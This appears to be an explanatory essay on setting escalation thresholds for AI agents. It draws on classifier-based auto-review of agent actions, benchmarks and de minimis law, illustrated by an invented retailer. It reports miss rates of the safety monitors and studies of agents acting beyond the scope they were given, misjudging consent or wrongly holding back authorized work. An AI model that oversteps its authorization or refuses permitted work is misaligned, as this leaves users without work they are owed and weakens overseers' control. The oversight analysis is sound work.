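# Setting thresholds below which AI agents need not escalate decisions to human overseers

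## What an escalation threshold is and what it trades off

An escalation threshold is a rule that separates the actions an AI agent may take alone from those it must first refer to a person. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments, as well as producing text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that reads the receipts from a business trip, categorizes the expenses and submits the claim through the company's own system. An agent works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, checking the result and adjusting, until it finishes the task or needs something from a person.

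An agent's overseer is the person with authority to approve, stop or reverse its actions. An agent escalates when it pauses an action and refers it to the overseer before it takes effect. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that suspends the agent's work until a higher authority responds. A message telling the overseer about a payment that has already gone out is useful, but it is a report rather than an escalation.

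An escalation threshold separates the actions an agent can take alone from those it must ask a human about first. Organizations that deploy agents usually sort actions into approval tiers and treat every action in a tier the same way. Anthropic's desktop app, for example, lets users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

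An escalation threshold can take several forms. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and lets it run only if the score is below a chosen number. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a boundary instead of a score. It runs freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists the events that trigger an approval request, such as an edit outside the permitted folders. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an agent that is 99 percent sure of success must still escalate before it permanently deletes a file.

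Even a deployer that writes no escalation rule has a threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every action an agent takes contains an implicit decision not to escalate. The study gave eight language models the likely accuracy of a prediction, then asked each model whether to act on its prediction or hand the decision to a human. With no threshold set by a deployer, GPT-5-mini tended to act once accuracy passed about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, tended to act only above about 91 percent.

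### Why the question became practical

When an agent worked for only seconds at a time in front of its user, the user could approve each step, but this became harder during 2025 and 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median stretch stayed at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) described agents that users leave running for hours. Vorwerck (2026) wrote in *Running auto mode in production* that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last that long or many run in parallel.

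*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. A second AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

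### An invented retailer

Most of the published numbers come from coding agents, but the problem is easier to see in retail. Suppose a store's customer-service agent also takes 10,000 actions a day.

| Action | Number a day | What a mistake could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Record lookups | 6,000 | A customer sees someone else's details |
| Refunds, averaging $40 | 3,000 | Money goes to someone with no claim to it |
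| Address changes | 900 | A thief receives the next parcel |
| Account closures | 100 | A customer loses an account they wanted to keep |

The retailer's staff can review 200 actions a day at $2 each, which covers 2 percent of the agent's work for $400. Reviewing everything would cost $20,000 a day and take fifty times the staff capacity. Reviewing just the refunds, which total $120,000 a day, would still cost $6,000 and take fifteen times the capacity. With its current staff, the retailer will let at least 9,800 actions a day go ahead unreviewed, and its threshold determines which ones.

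### Missed harms and false alarms

A threshold can go wrong in two ways. A harmful action can be below it and take effect without review (a missed harm, or false negative), or a harmless action can be above it and take up a reviewer's time (a false alarm, or false positive).

Suppose the retailer escalates only account closures. Its staff have 100 reviews to do, half of what they can manage, and every fraudulent address change goes through. If the retailer also escalates address changes, every fraudulent one is sent to a person, but so is every change from a customer who has simply moved house. The queue grows to 1,000, five times what the staff can handle. As long as the rule treats all address changes alike, the retailer can reduce missed fraud only by adding unnecessary reviews, or the reverse. To reduce both, it needs better information, such as whether an expensive order followed the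 address change within minutes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates on both sides of this tradeoff. Auto mode replaces most human approvals with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic tuned a fast first stage to block when in doubt. It blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions (false alarms) and allowed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones (missed harms). A slower second stage then re-examined the blocked actions, which brought the overall false-alarm rate down to 0.4 percent but raised the missed-harm rate to 17 percent. Missed harms rose because the second stage released some dangerous actions that the first had blocked, and it never saw those the first had allowed. The missed-harm rates are rough because they come from only 52 actions, while the false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions.

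If nearly all of the retailer's 10,000 actions are harmless, a filter with the first stage's false-alarm rate would send staff about 850 harmless actions a day, more than four times their capacity. A filter with the combined rate for both stages would send about 40.

A missed harm and a false alarm are seldom equally bad. Turan penalized a guard (the program that decides what to escalate) 50 points for letting through an action that should never run, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for escalating a safe one. On 125 deliberately difficult coding actions, the guard caught everything it should have stopped only when it also escalated practically every safe action. Under the weights Turan chose, the best setting escalated nearly everything, but Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would have favored escalating less. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens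 after the stop. In Claude Code, it usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for another route. At the retailer, it costs $2 and keeps a customer waiting. False alarms also add to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, and so can lead to missed harms.

A test that counts only harmful actions can give a high score to an agent that never acts. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) therefore includes 56 workplace scenarios, out of 106, in which the right answer is to proceed, and reports how often models wrongly hold back authorized work. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured both kinds of error in ten models, using the majority view of three human annotators as the reference. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 54.8 percent of the cases where most annotators would have stopped, and stopped in 19.4 percent of those where most would have acted. For Gemini 3.5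 Flash-Lite, the figures were 20.2 and 29.0 percent. The annotators were all computer-science students, and all three agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. These percentages therefore measure disagreement with one small group, and another group might have judged the scenarios differently.

### Severity, likelihood and authorization

Three factors affect whether an agent should escalate an action, and people often merge them: how much harm the action could do, how likely that harm is, and whether someone with the authority to approve the action has done so. Multiplying the probability of harm by its size gives the expected loss, which combines the first two factors and can be compared with the cost of a review but doesn't account for authorization.

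At the retailer, closing an account by mistake would be serious, but a mistake is unlikely when the customer has clearly asked for the closure. A $40 refund to a customer who only wanted to know where a parcel was does little damage, but nobody authorized it. The agent also answers to both the customer and the retailer. A customer can request a refund, but the authority to grant one comes from the retailer, whose returns policy covers only some requests.

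Pochampally built pairs of scenarios to test such features separately. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent either moves a thumbnail image to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. In another, the agent makes the same calendar edit, but the user has asked it either to move the meeting or only to look for conflicts and report back. The rate at which models chose to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points when the instruction no longer covered the action, compared with 17 to 63 points when the action became irreversible. Human annotators were less strict about scope than the models, with their votes for acting falling from 80.6 to 52.8 percent. There were only twelve pairs for each feature, and some of the reversibility pairs also changed something else, so the difference between the two effects is only indicative.

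Working systems also misjudge authorization. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through and found that in most cases the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests for the reverse mistake with tasks that look alarming but are legitimate in context, which an agent judging by appearance alone will wrongly refuse.

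Developers have begun to assess an action's risk separately from its authorization. In OpenAI's internal use of Codex, the automatic reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them (OpenAI, 2026). In its study of flagged sessions, Anthropic graded the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action on separate scales. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues for checking permission before risk. A low risk score could not then override, for example, a policy against sending personal data to an outside address without explicit approval. The score would only decide how much scrutiny a permitted action gets.

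An overseer's approval does not always settle whether an action was authorized. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated agent, and counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even when the participant approved it. Among participants who had set standing rules for the agent, 148 such actions ran, 133 of them after the participant approved them. Whether those 133 were errors depends on whether the person approving them had the authority to widen the task. Someone using an agent for their own errands does, but a retailer's reviewer who approves a refund outside the returns policy may not.

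### Asking for permission and asking for facts

An escalation threshold governs requests for permission, but an agent may also stop because it lacks information. Pochampally labels the two kinds of request separately because they call for different remedies. An agent needs permission when it asks whether it may permanently delete a file, and information when it asks which of two files with the same name the user means. Further searching may turn up the information, but it can't supply permission, which the agent can lack even when it knows everything relevant.

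Requests for approval are a minority of stops in practice. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. Seeking approval or confirmation before an action accounted for 11 percent. Offering the user a choice between approaches accounted for 35 percent, clarifying vague or incomplete requests for 13 percent, and asking for missing credentials or access for 12 percent. A deployer that measured oversight by the number of stops would mostly be counting stops made for reasons other than approval.

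Requests for approval and requests for clarification compete for the same people's attention. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) distinguishes pauses for high-stakes or irreversible actions from pauses to resolve ambiguity, and warns that too many approval requests can make reviews worse. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats asking a question as using a person's limited attention to get information. When several tasks depend on one person, an agent that looks up a missing fact itself leaves that person free to help with another task.

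Asking for permission and a fact in the same question also causes problems. When Pochampally answered agents' questions with a plain yes, that resolved 97.5 percent of simple permission questions but a much smaller share of those that also needed a fact. Suppose a customer of the invented retailer has two open orders and the agent asks a member of staff whether it may refund "the order". A yes grants permission but leaves unclear which order it covers. The agent would do better to ask the customer which order they mean first, and to use one of the day's 200 reviews only if the refund itself needs approval.

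## Why law and regulation disregard some small harms

Every escalation threshold lets some harm through unreviewed, so whoever sets one needs a reason to accept that harm. Courts and regulators often start from the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*. Judge Williams of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, translated it in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) as "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Lawyers call a matter de minimis if it is too small for the law or a regulator to act on.

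One reason law and regulation disregard some small harms is that investigating a risk and choosing a response can cost more than the harm they might prevent. Another is that enforcement is scarce, so an inspector who pursues a trivial breach isn't available for a serious one. Either reason can apply without the other. A retailer with idle staff would still waste money by spending $2 to review a 10-cent mistake, while a retailer with too few staff may have to skip reviews worth far more than $2. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* cites Calabresi and Bobbitt's observation that scarcity often reflects a choice about what to give up, rather than an absolute lack. The understaffed retailer, for instance, could hire more reviewers.

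A third reason is fairness to the people and companies a rule covers. Williams thought courts should avoid imposing pointless burdens on them, especially because their customers almost always lose something too.

Finally, people already accept similar risks in daily life. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1980 that driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk, yet few people call them unsafe. Williams mentioned eating one peanut every 250 days with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a mold poison. That carries a lifetime cancer risk of about one in a million, as does spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington, where cosmic radiation is weaker. But familiarity is weak evidence that a risk is acceptable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) note in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that radon gas occurs naturally and is clearly not negligible.

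The National Academies chapter also suggests that a de minimis rule is politically attractive because it lets regulators account for practical limits without openly trading risk against cost, which many people find offensive and some laws prohibit. This appeal doesn't justify any particular cut-off, because whoever picks the number still trades risk against cost.

### Small harms and small chances of large harms

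The word "negligible" can describe a small harm or a large but unlikely one. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, distinguishes the de minimis rule in tort law, which bars compensation for tiny injuries, from the cut-offs in risk regulation, which usually concern tiny probabilities of death or disease.

Suppose one agent underpays a refund by 4 cents, and another takes an action with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $40,000. Both have an expected loss of 4 cents. The underpayment can't cost more than that on a single refund, but the other action could wipe out a customer's savings.

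Writers disagree about which of these counts as de minimis. According to Lundgren and Stefánsson, the philosopher Martin Peterson defines de minimis risks by probability alone, while the risk analyst Joseph Fiksel defines them by expected loss. Under Peterson's definition, only the $40,000 risk could be de minimis, because the 4-cent loss is certain. Under Fiksel's, either both are de minimis or neither is, because their expected losses are equal. An instruction to escalate anything "non-negligible" is therefore ambiguous unless the deployer also tells the agent which definition to use.

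### How US courts have limited the principle

*Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) concerned a review that the Clean Air Act required before anyone built or modified a major source of pollution in an area with clean air. The Environmental Protection Agency had excused some smaller sources under the 50-ton exemption. The D.C. Circuit accepted that most regulatory statutes let an agency exempt trivial cases, since courts should be reluctant to require "pointless expenditures of effort". But the agency has to show that regulating those cases would bring a gain of "trivial or no value". If it admits the gain is real but thinks the cost is higher, it needs authority from the statute itself to weigh the two.

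If reviewing a refund costs the retailer $2 and prevents an average loss of $1, skipping the reviews makes financial sense. But across 3,000 refunds a day, the retailer accepts $3,000 in losses that reviews would have prevented. Calling each loss trivial would hide the fact that this is a cost-benefit decision.

The court also said that an agency that can't keep up with its work may depart from the letter of a statute if compliance is impossible. The agency must prove this, and the burden is especially heavy if it asks for an exemption before it has tried to comply. The court repeated an earlier warning that officials may turn a remedy meant for extreme cases into a routine convenience. In another case, the EPA argued that it could not process millions of permit applications for polluted runoff. The court answered that the agency could issue general permits, each covering a whole class of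 sources, instead of exempting all the sources.

In the Benzene case (1980), the Supreme Court reviewed a rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that cut the permitted workplace exposure to benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA reasoned that nobody had proved any level of a carcinogen safe, so it had to set the lowest feasible limit. It had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused leukemia, and industry testimony suggested that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers.

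The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens's lead opinion held that OSHA first had to find a "significant" risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor might well be. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and he left it to the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. OSHA could also keep monitoring workers exposed below its limit to check the assumptions behind it.

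Congress had limited the relevant provision to "material" impairment of health, so the government argued that OSHA could ignore minor harms but could not ignore any risk of a serious one, however small. The Supreme Court rejected this reading, so a sufficiently remote chance of death could also fall outside OSHA's authority. The Court did not decide whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits after finding a significant risk. In 1981, it upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust without requiring that comparison.

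In *Public Citizen v. Young*, the D.C. Circuit considered a statute that allowed no exception for trivial risks. The Delaney Clause barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any color additive "found ... to induce cancer in man or animal". The FDA found that two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, caused cancer in laboratory animals. But a scientific panel estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19, so the FDA treated the risks as de minimis and approved both dyes.

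Williams agreed that these risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". In a neighboring provision, Congress had given the agency discretion over other safety hazards but not over carcinogens. A House committee had also rejected scientists' proposal to exempt minute amounts. Williams thought the remedy was to ask Congress to change the law. Fiksel (1987), in *De Minimis Risk*, complained that US risk statutes often make absolute demands that nobody can realistically meet.

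An absolute rule can even increase risk. Williams imagined a manufacturer that can't use a carcinogenic dye with a one-in-20-million lifetime risk and switches to a permitted toxic dye with a one-in-10-million risk. Congress might still have had sensible reasons for the rule, such as public alarm about cancer and the low value it placed on food and cosmetic colors. An exemption would not have saved the FDA any work, because the agency learned how small the risks were only by adding a full risk assessment to the animal tests.

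Courts have continued to allow exemptions where a statute does not explicitly forbid them. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Ober v. Whitman* (2001), the Ninth Circuit let the EPA exempt minor sources of particle pollution around Phoenix after finding no explicit provision against it.

### Adler's argument against cut-offs

The courts asked what Congress had authorized. Adler, a law professor, asked whether cut-offs for low probabilities are morally justified in the first place.

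The argument begins with ideal moral theory, which describes how people should act if they could calculate anything instantly at no cost and always did what morality required. If such a person judges actions by their consequences, an action's value is:

*p* × (value if the outcome happens) + (1 − *p*) × (value if it does not)

An outcome's weight is proportional to its probability, *p*, however small *p* is. A cut-off treats *p* as zero below some level, which will produce the wrong choice in some cases.

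Suppose the retailer's agent could save 1 cent by skipping an identity check before looking up a customer's record, but skipping it adds a one-in-a-million chance of a data leak costing $50,000. The expected loss is 5 cents, so the check is worth doing. Under a rule that ignores anything less likely than one in 100,000, the agent would treat the leak as impossible and skip the check.

People who base morality on individual rights may find a cut-off more attractive, because it seems plausible that imposing a tiny risk wrongs nobody. Adler imagines someone playing Russian roulette on another person for thrills, using a bomb with a one-in-10-million chance of exploding. If the bomb explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim. Driving to work also puts other people at risk, but it has benefits that the game lacks. Adler therefore thinks a rights-based view should permit a risk only when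 the benefits are large enough, however small the risk is.

Adler illustrates this with a factory process that causes 10 more deaths a year than a cleaner alternative but saves $70 million. At $6 million per life, the deaths cost $60 million, and someone who takes rights seriously would want a much larger benefit before allowing them. If the risk fell a hundredfold and the savings stayed the same, the savings would be more than 100 times the cost of the deaths, and the process might be acceptable. If the savings also fell a hundredfold, the process would be as wrong as before, even though no individual would face a risk above one in a million.

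Theories based on a hypothetical social contract don't clearly support a cut-off either. If self-interested parties maximize their expected benefit, the formula above applies to each of them. If they guard against the worst possible outcome, as John Rawls proposed, they have to consider every possible outcome, however unlikely. Adler leaves open whether other versions, such as those with altruistic parties, could support a cut-off.

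Adler thinks the most promising defense of cut-offs is that real decision-makers can't calculate everything. A quick screening test can save effort if a full analysis takes a lot of work and enough cases pass the test. But the effort saved has to justify the extra mistakes, since flipping a coin for every decision would save even more effort.

Adler argues that no one has a good method for telling when a shortcut, such as ignoring small harms, is justified. To find out exactly how a shortcut compares with a full analysis, a regulator would have to carry out the full analysis, which defeats the purpose of the shortcut. The regulator could make a rougher comparison, but that is another shortcut that needs justification. Value-of-information theory, the standard method for deciding whether to gather more evidence, accounts for the cost of experiments and observations but assumes that the calculations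 take little effort.

Clear cut-offs might also restrain officials who would otherwise bend the rules, though Adler doubts that they do this well. A court can't check whether an agency has estimated a one-in-a-million risk correctly as easily as a police officer can check whether a car is going 55 miles an hour. The same difficulty arises if an agent estimates the risk of its own actions and escalates only those above a certain score.

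### When small risks and harms add up

A cut-off on the risk to each person takes no account of how many people face it. The National Academies chapter works through a yearly risk of death of one in a million:

| People exposed | Calculation | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| 230 million | 230,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 230 |

The first figure amounts to one death every thousand years. The second applies the same risk to the whole US population at the time. A regulator that looked only at individual risk would treat the two cases alike, although saving 230 lives justifies far more effort. Even supporters of de minimis levels say that setting them requires considering both individual and population risk (for example, Ricci, Cox and Baram, 1987, *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment*).

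Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this problem into a dilemma. If the 230 million people lived in 230,000 towns of 1,000 each, every town would expect 0.001 deaths a year and could decide that the risk is too small to consider. Together, the towns would dismiss about 230 deaths a year, even though it is practically certain that people would die. To avoid this, a regulator would have to apply the cut-off to the whole population, taking into account people exposed in the future and the effects of other chemicals introduced later. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no real decision-maker can do that. A cut-off applied that broadly would no longer make decisions easier, which was the best reason for having one.

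Derek Parfit raised a similar problem about harms too small to notice in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers, each with his own victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns the switch on his machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change the arrangement so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is part of a set of acts that together cause serious harm.

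Parfit similarly argued that people can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when it affects a great many people or comes up very often, because the large number offsets the small probability.

### The dispute over ignoring remote risks

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring a small risk in a single decision. They describe an analyst who must rank playground paints by health risk alone. Two paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the analyst ignores that risk, the paints rank equally, although the safer one is at least as good whatever happens and better if a child with the condition uses the playground. Decision theorists call this dominance, and most would reject a rule that allows choosing the dominated option.

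Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defended the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. Their critics responded the same year in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*

The philosopher Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), sets the threshold by how abnormal an event would be instead of how improbable it is. An event is abnormal if it would need special explanation given the available evidence. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) objects that this version still permits dominated choices and could lead people to ignore risks that are cheap to prevent or extremely severe, such as high levels of radon in building materials.

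In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith answered the dominance objection with a tie-breaker. Someone who finds two options equal after ignoring remote risks should count those risks before choosing, which leads the analyst to the safer paint. On radon, Smith argued that knowing average levels are low does not make a high level abnormal. But if a thorough test had found the materials safe, a high level would need explaining, and people might be entitled to ignore that possibility.

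Smith thinks it is sometimes acceptable to ignore even a risk of catastrophe. For example, a shopper might be choosing between two grocery stores. The route to the closer, cheaper one passes some diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, derailing urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. The probability is tiny, but the harm is so large that multiplying the two could outweigh the savings in distance and price, so the shopper might have to choose the other store. Smith thinks this calculation gives the wrong answer, however quickly it can be done.

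The example is persuasive, but the shopper makes only one trip and has no good way to estimate the probability. A company that repeats an action millions of times, however, should expect some rare failures and can keep records of them.

### Which reasons apply to an agent that repeats a decision

The retailer's agent looks up 6,000 customer records a day, or about 2.2 million a year. If each lookup without an identity check carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $50,000 leak, a retailer that skips every check should expect about two leaks a year. It would save about $22,000 a year and lose an average of about $110,000. Small certain losses also add up. Underpaying 3,000 refunds a day by 4 cents each would take almost $44,000 a year from customers. A deployer therefore has to consider the total yearly harm from each kind of action as well as the harm from a single one, and may want to set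 a cumulative cap.

The arguments about scarce staff and the effort of making decisions apply strongly to agents, since the retailer can review only 2 percent of its agent's actions. But sorting actions has to take less work than reviewing them. An agent that ran a lengthy risk assessment on every $40 refund would repeat the FDA's experience with the dyes. A simple rule could instead use the amount and the customer's order history. If staff are short, the reasoning in *Alabama Power* favors looking for a less labor-intensive form of control before dropping control. The retailer might approve standing conditions for a whole class of refunds, much as the EPA could issue a general permit.

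The fairness argument also applies to AI agents, since holding up every address change would burden many honest customers for little benefit. The argument from everyday risk is weaker. A driver chooses to drive and benefits from the trip, but when a retailer skips an identity check, it keeps the savings while its customers bear the risk, often without knowing. Adler argues that whether people are compensated for a risk depends on how much they benefit from the activity, not on whether others bear the risk too.

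These reasons do not entitle an agent to make its own exceptions to an absolute rule. If a deployer prohibits an action outright and the agent finds a case that looks harmless, it should refer the case to whoever has authority to change the rule, much as Williams directed the FDA to Congress.

Repetition makes Adler's problem of justifying a cut-off easier to handle. The retailer processes 900 address changes a day, so it can review a few hundred thoroughly, count the fraudulent ones and use the result to decide how to treat the next 100,000. The full analysis then takes very little work per decision. The retailer can also log everything its agent does, which makes the total easier to track than a population's exposure to every future chemical. But the sample has to resemble later cases, and a small sample provides little information about rare events. If staff reviewed 300 randomly chosen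 address changes and found no fraud, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, or nine fraudulent changes a day.

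## How regulators have set their cut-offs

A regulator that disregards small harms has to decide where to set the cut-off, who must show that a case falls below it, and what to assume when evidence is missing. Regulators of food, workplaces, company accounts, subsidies and personal data have answered these questions differently, and a deployer can borrow from several of them.

### One in a million

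The best-known cut-off in risk regulation is a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. Kelly, in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traces it to a scare over weedkiller in cranberries just before Thanksgiving in 1959. The US health department asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what level. Two of the institute's scientists, Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, called a dose "virtually safe" if it carried a lifetime risk of no more than one in 100 million. According to Kelly, Mantel said "We just pulled it out of a hat" when asked how he had chosen that number.

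The FDA needed a numerical cut-off because of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a carcinogenic drug that farmers gave to cattle. In 1962, Congress exempted drugs like DES from the Delaney Clause, provided that an FDA-approved test would find no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. A drug's legality therefore depended on how sensitive the test was, and tests were improving quickly. According to the National Academies chapter, chemists had learned to detect some substances at parts per billion or even per trillion, levels that had been undetectable a decade earlier. The FDA decided to set an acceptable level of risk first, and then require a test sensitive enough to find the residue that would cause it.

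The FDA loosened its limit on permitted cancer risk over the *Sensitivity of the Method* rulemakings of 1973, 1977 and 1979. In 1973 it proposed Mantel and Bryan's level of one in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". Many commenters thought this unnecessarily strict, and the 1977 final rule raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to one in a million. In 1979, the FDA explained that the earlier level had been "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". It wanted the highest level that would not significantly increase human cancer risk, so that farmers and food companies could use the products. Outside suggestions had ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100 million. The agency found it hard to choose between one in 10,000 and one in a million, and took the more cautious level.

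Joseph Rodricks, in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), credits the move to Peter Barton Hutt, then the FDA's general counsel. Rodricks says Hutt paired the looser risk target with a more cautious way of estimating risk, a linear model in which risk falls in proportion to dose and no dose above zero is free of risk. Researchers had shown that Mantel and Bryan's procedure could underestimate the risk at low doses, but the 1977 rule still used it, and so relaxed the target without adopting the linear model. Because the estimated risk depends on the model, a risk target means little unless the regulator also specifies how to calculate the risk.

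The current rule, *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987), still used a one-in-a-million risk level in August 2026, calculated for the test animals. The company seeking approval must supply the cancer studies, measurements of how fast residues disappear, and a suitable test method. If no method is sensitive enough, the FDA can refuse the drug. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel confirmed that power in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), but concluded that the FDA could not treat a residue it had detected as "no residue" just because the risk was tiny. The FDA then removed its old definition in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*. The one-in-a-million level now determines how sensitive the test must be, and anything the approved test detects counts as a residue.

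Other agencies apply the one-in-a-million threshold to different people. Adler reports that the Environmental Protection Agency applies it to the person most exposed to a carcinogenic air pollutant, while the FDA applies it to a heavy consumer, at the 90th percentile, of carcinogenic food additives that the Delaney Clause doesn't cover. OSHA, the workplace regulator, generally leaves a carcinogen unregulated only if the risk over a working life is well below one in 1,000. When Congress replaced the Delaney Clause for pesticide residues in 1996, the House report again gave one in a million as the expected upper limit on lifetime risk (Walker 2001, *Some Dangers of Taking Precautions Without Adopting the Precautionary Principle*).

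A deployer that copies this method should therefore say whose risk it is limiting and over what period. Suppose the invented retailer has a million customers and decides that no more than one in 100,000 should lose an account by mistake each year. That allows 10 wrongful closures among the roughly 36,500 the agent makes each year, or one in 3,650. To be about 95 percent confident that the agent meets that rate, staff would have to check roughly 11,000 closures and find no mistakes, which would take almost four months at 100 closures a day. If the retailer can't check that many, it can't verify that the agent meets the target. The FDA withholds approval when a test is inadequate, and the retailer could likewise keep asking a person about every closure.

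### From cancer data to half a part per billion

Small amounts of chemicals pass from packaging into food. The FDA once put all of them through the full approval process for food additives, even those nobody expected to matter. Its *Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) created a shorter review for substances that make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. Many of these substances have never been tested for toxicity, so the FDA had to choose a level that would be safe even if one later turned out to cause cancer.

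The FDA started with 477 chemicals known to cause cancer in animals. It measured each one's potency by its TD50, the daily dose that gives cancer to half the test animals, after correcting for tumors that would have appeared anyway, so a lower TD50 means a more potent carcinogen. On a logarithmic scale, the potencies formed a bell curve, and the agency based its threshold on the most likely value. One commenter wanted it to use the average TD50 instead. The agency refused because weak carcinogens have very high TD50s, which would have raised the average and produced a looser limit.

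The next step is to get from a dose that causes cancer in half the animals to one with a negligible risk. *Extractables and Leachables in Pharmaceutical Products* describes the usual linear method. The TD50 corresponds to a risk of one in two, so dividing it by 50,000 gives a risk of one in 100,000, and dividing it by 500,000 gives one in a million. A simplified calculation shows how this can lead to the FDA's threshold. Take a carcinogen with a TD50 of 12.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a person who weighs 60 kilograms:

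- 12.5 mg × 60 = 750 mg a day, for a risk of one in two
- 750 mg ÷ 500,000 = 1.5 micrograms a day, for a risk of one in a million
- 1.5 micrograms ÷ 3,000 grams of food and drink = 0.5 parts per billion

The FDA assumes that a person consumes 3,000 grams a day, half solid food and half liquid. The TD50 here is only an example. A carcinogen ten times as potent would carry a risk of one in 100,000 at the same intake. The FDA found that most known carcinogens, but not all, would carry a risk below one in a million at 0.5 parts per billion. Drug regulators, using different assumptions, associate the same 1.5 micrograms a day with a risk of one in 100,000, according to *A simple approach to assess the cancer risk of occupational exposure*.

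The safety margin comes mostly from the assumptions. The FDA assumed that people would eat the substance every day for life, although packaging materials change. If a company knows only how much of a chemical is in the packaging, the agency assumes that all of it reaches the food. If a test finds none, the agency assumes an amount based on the smallest quantity the test could have found. The agency also checked other kinds of poisoning. In two-year feeding studies of 220 compounds, only five caused harm below 1,000 parts per billion, and none did below 100, which is 200 times the threshold.

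Industry argued in eight comments that a threshold of 0.5 parts per billion was too strict. Some of the comments proposed 5 parts per billion for substances that had passed certain short-term tests, or 100 for those that had passed two-year cancer studies. The FDA was open to higher thresholds for tested substances but expected those who wanted them to supply the supporting data, and it said that nobody had supplied enough.

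The number is only one of the FDA's conditions. Companies can't use the shorter review for a known or suspected carcinogen, however little of it reaches food. They also can't grant themselves the exemption, because experts disagree about how to estimate exposure and the agency wanted consistent decisions. The FDA refused to exempt whole families of chemicals after looking at one or two members, citing a group of 75 dioxins whose toxicity varies widely. Each exemption covers a particular use, and the agency can withdraw it if new evidence appears.

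Even with these conditions, the process saves a lot of work. The FDA estimated that a request would take a company 68 hours to prepare, or 108 with laboratory work, compared with 2,600 for a full petition. A pilot study found that the agency could usually answer in three to four months instead of one to two years.

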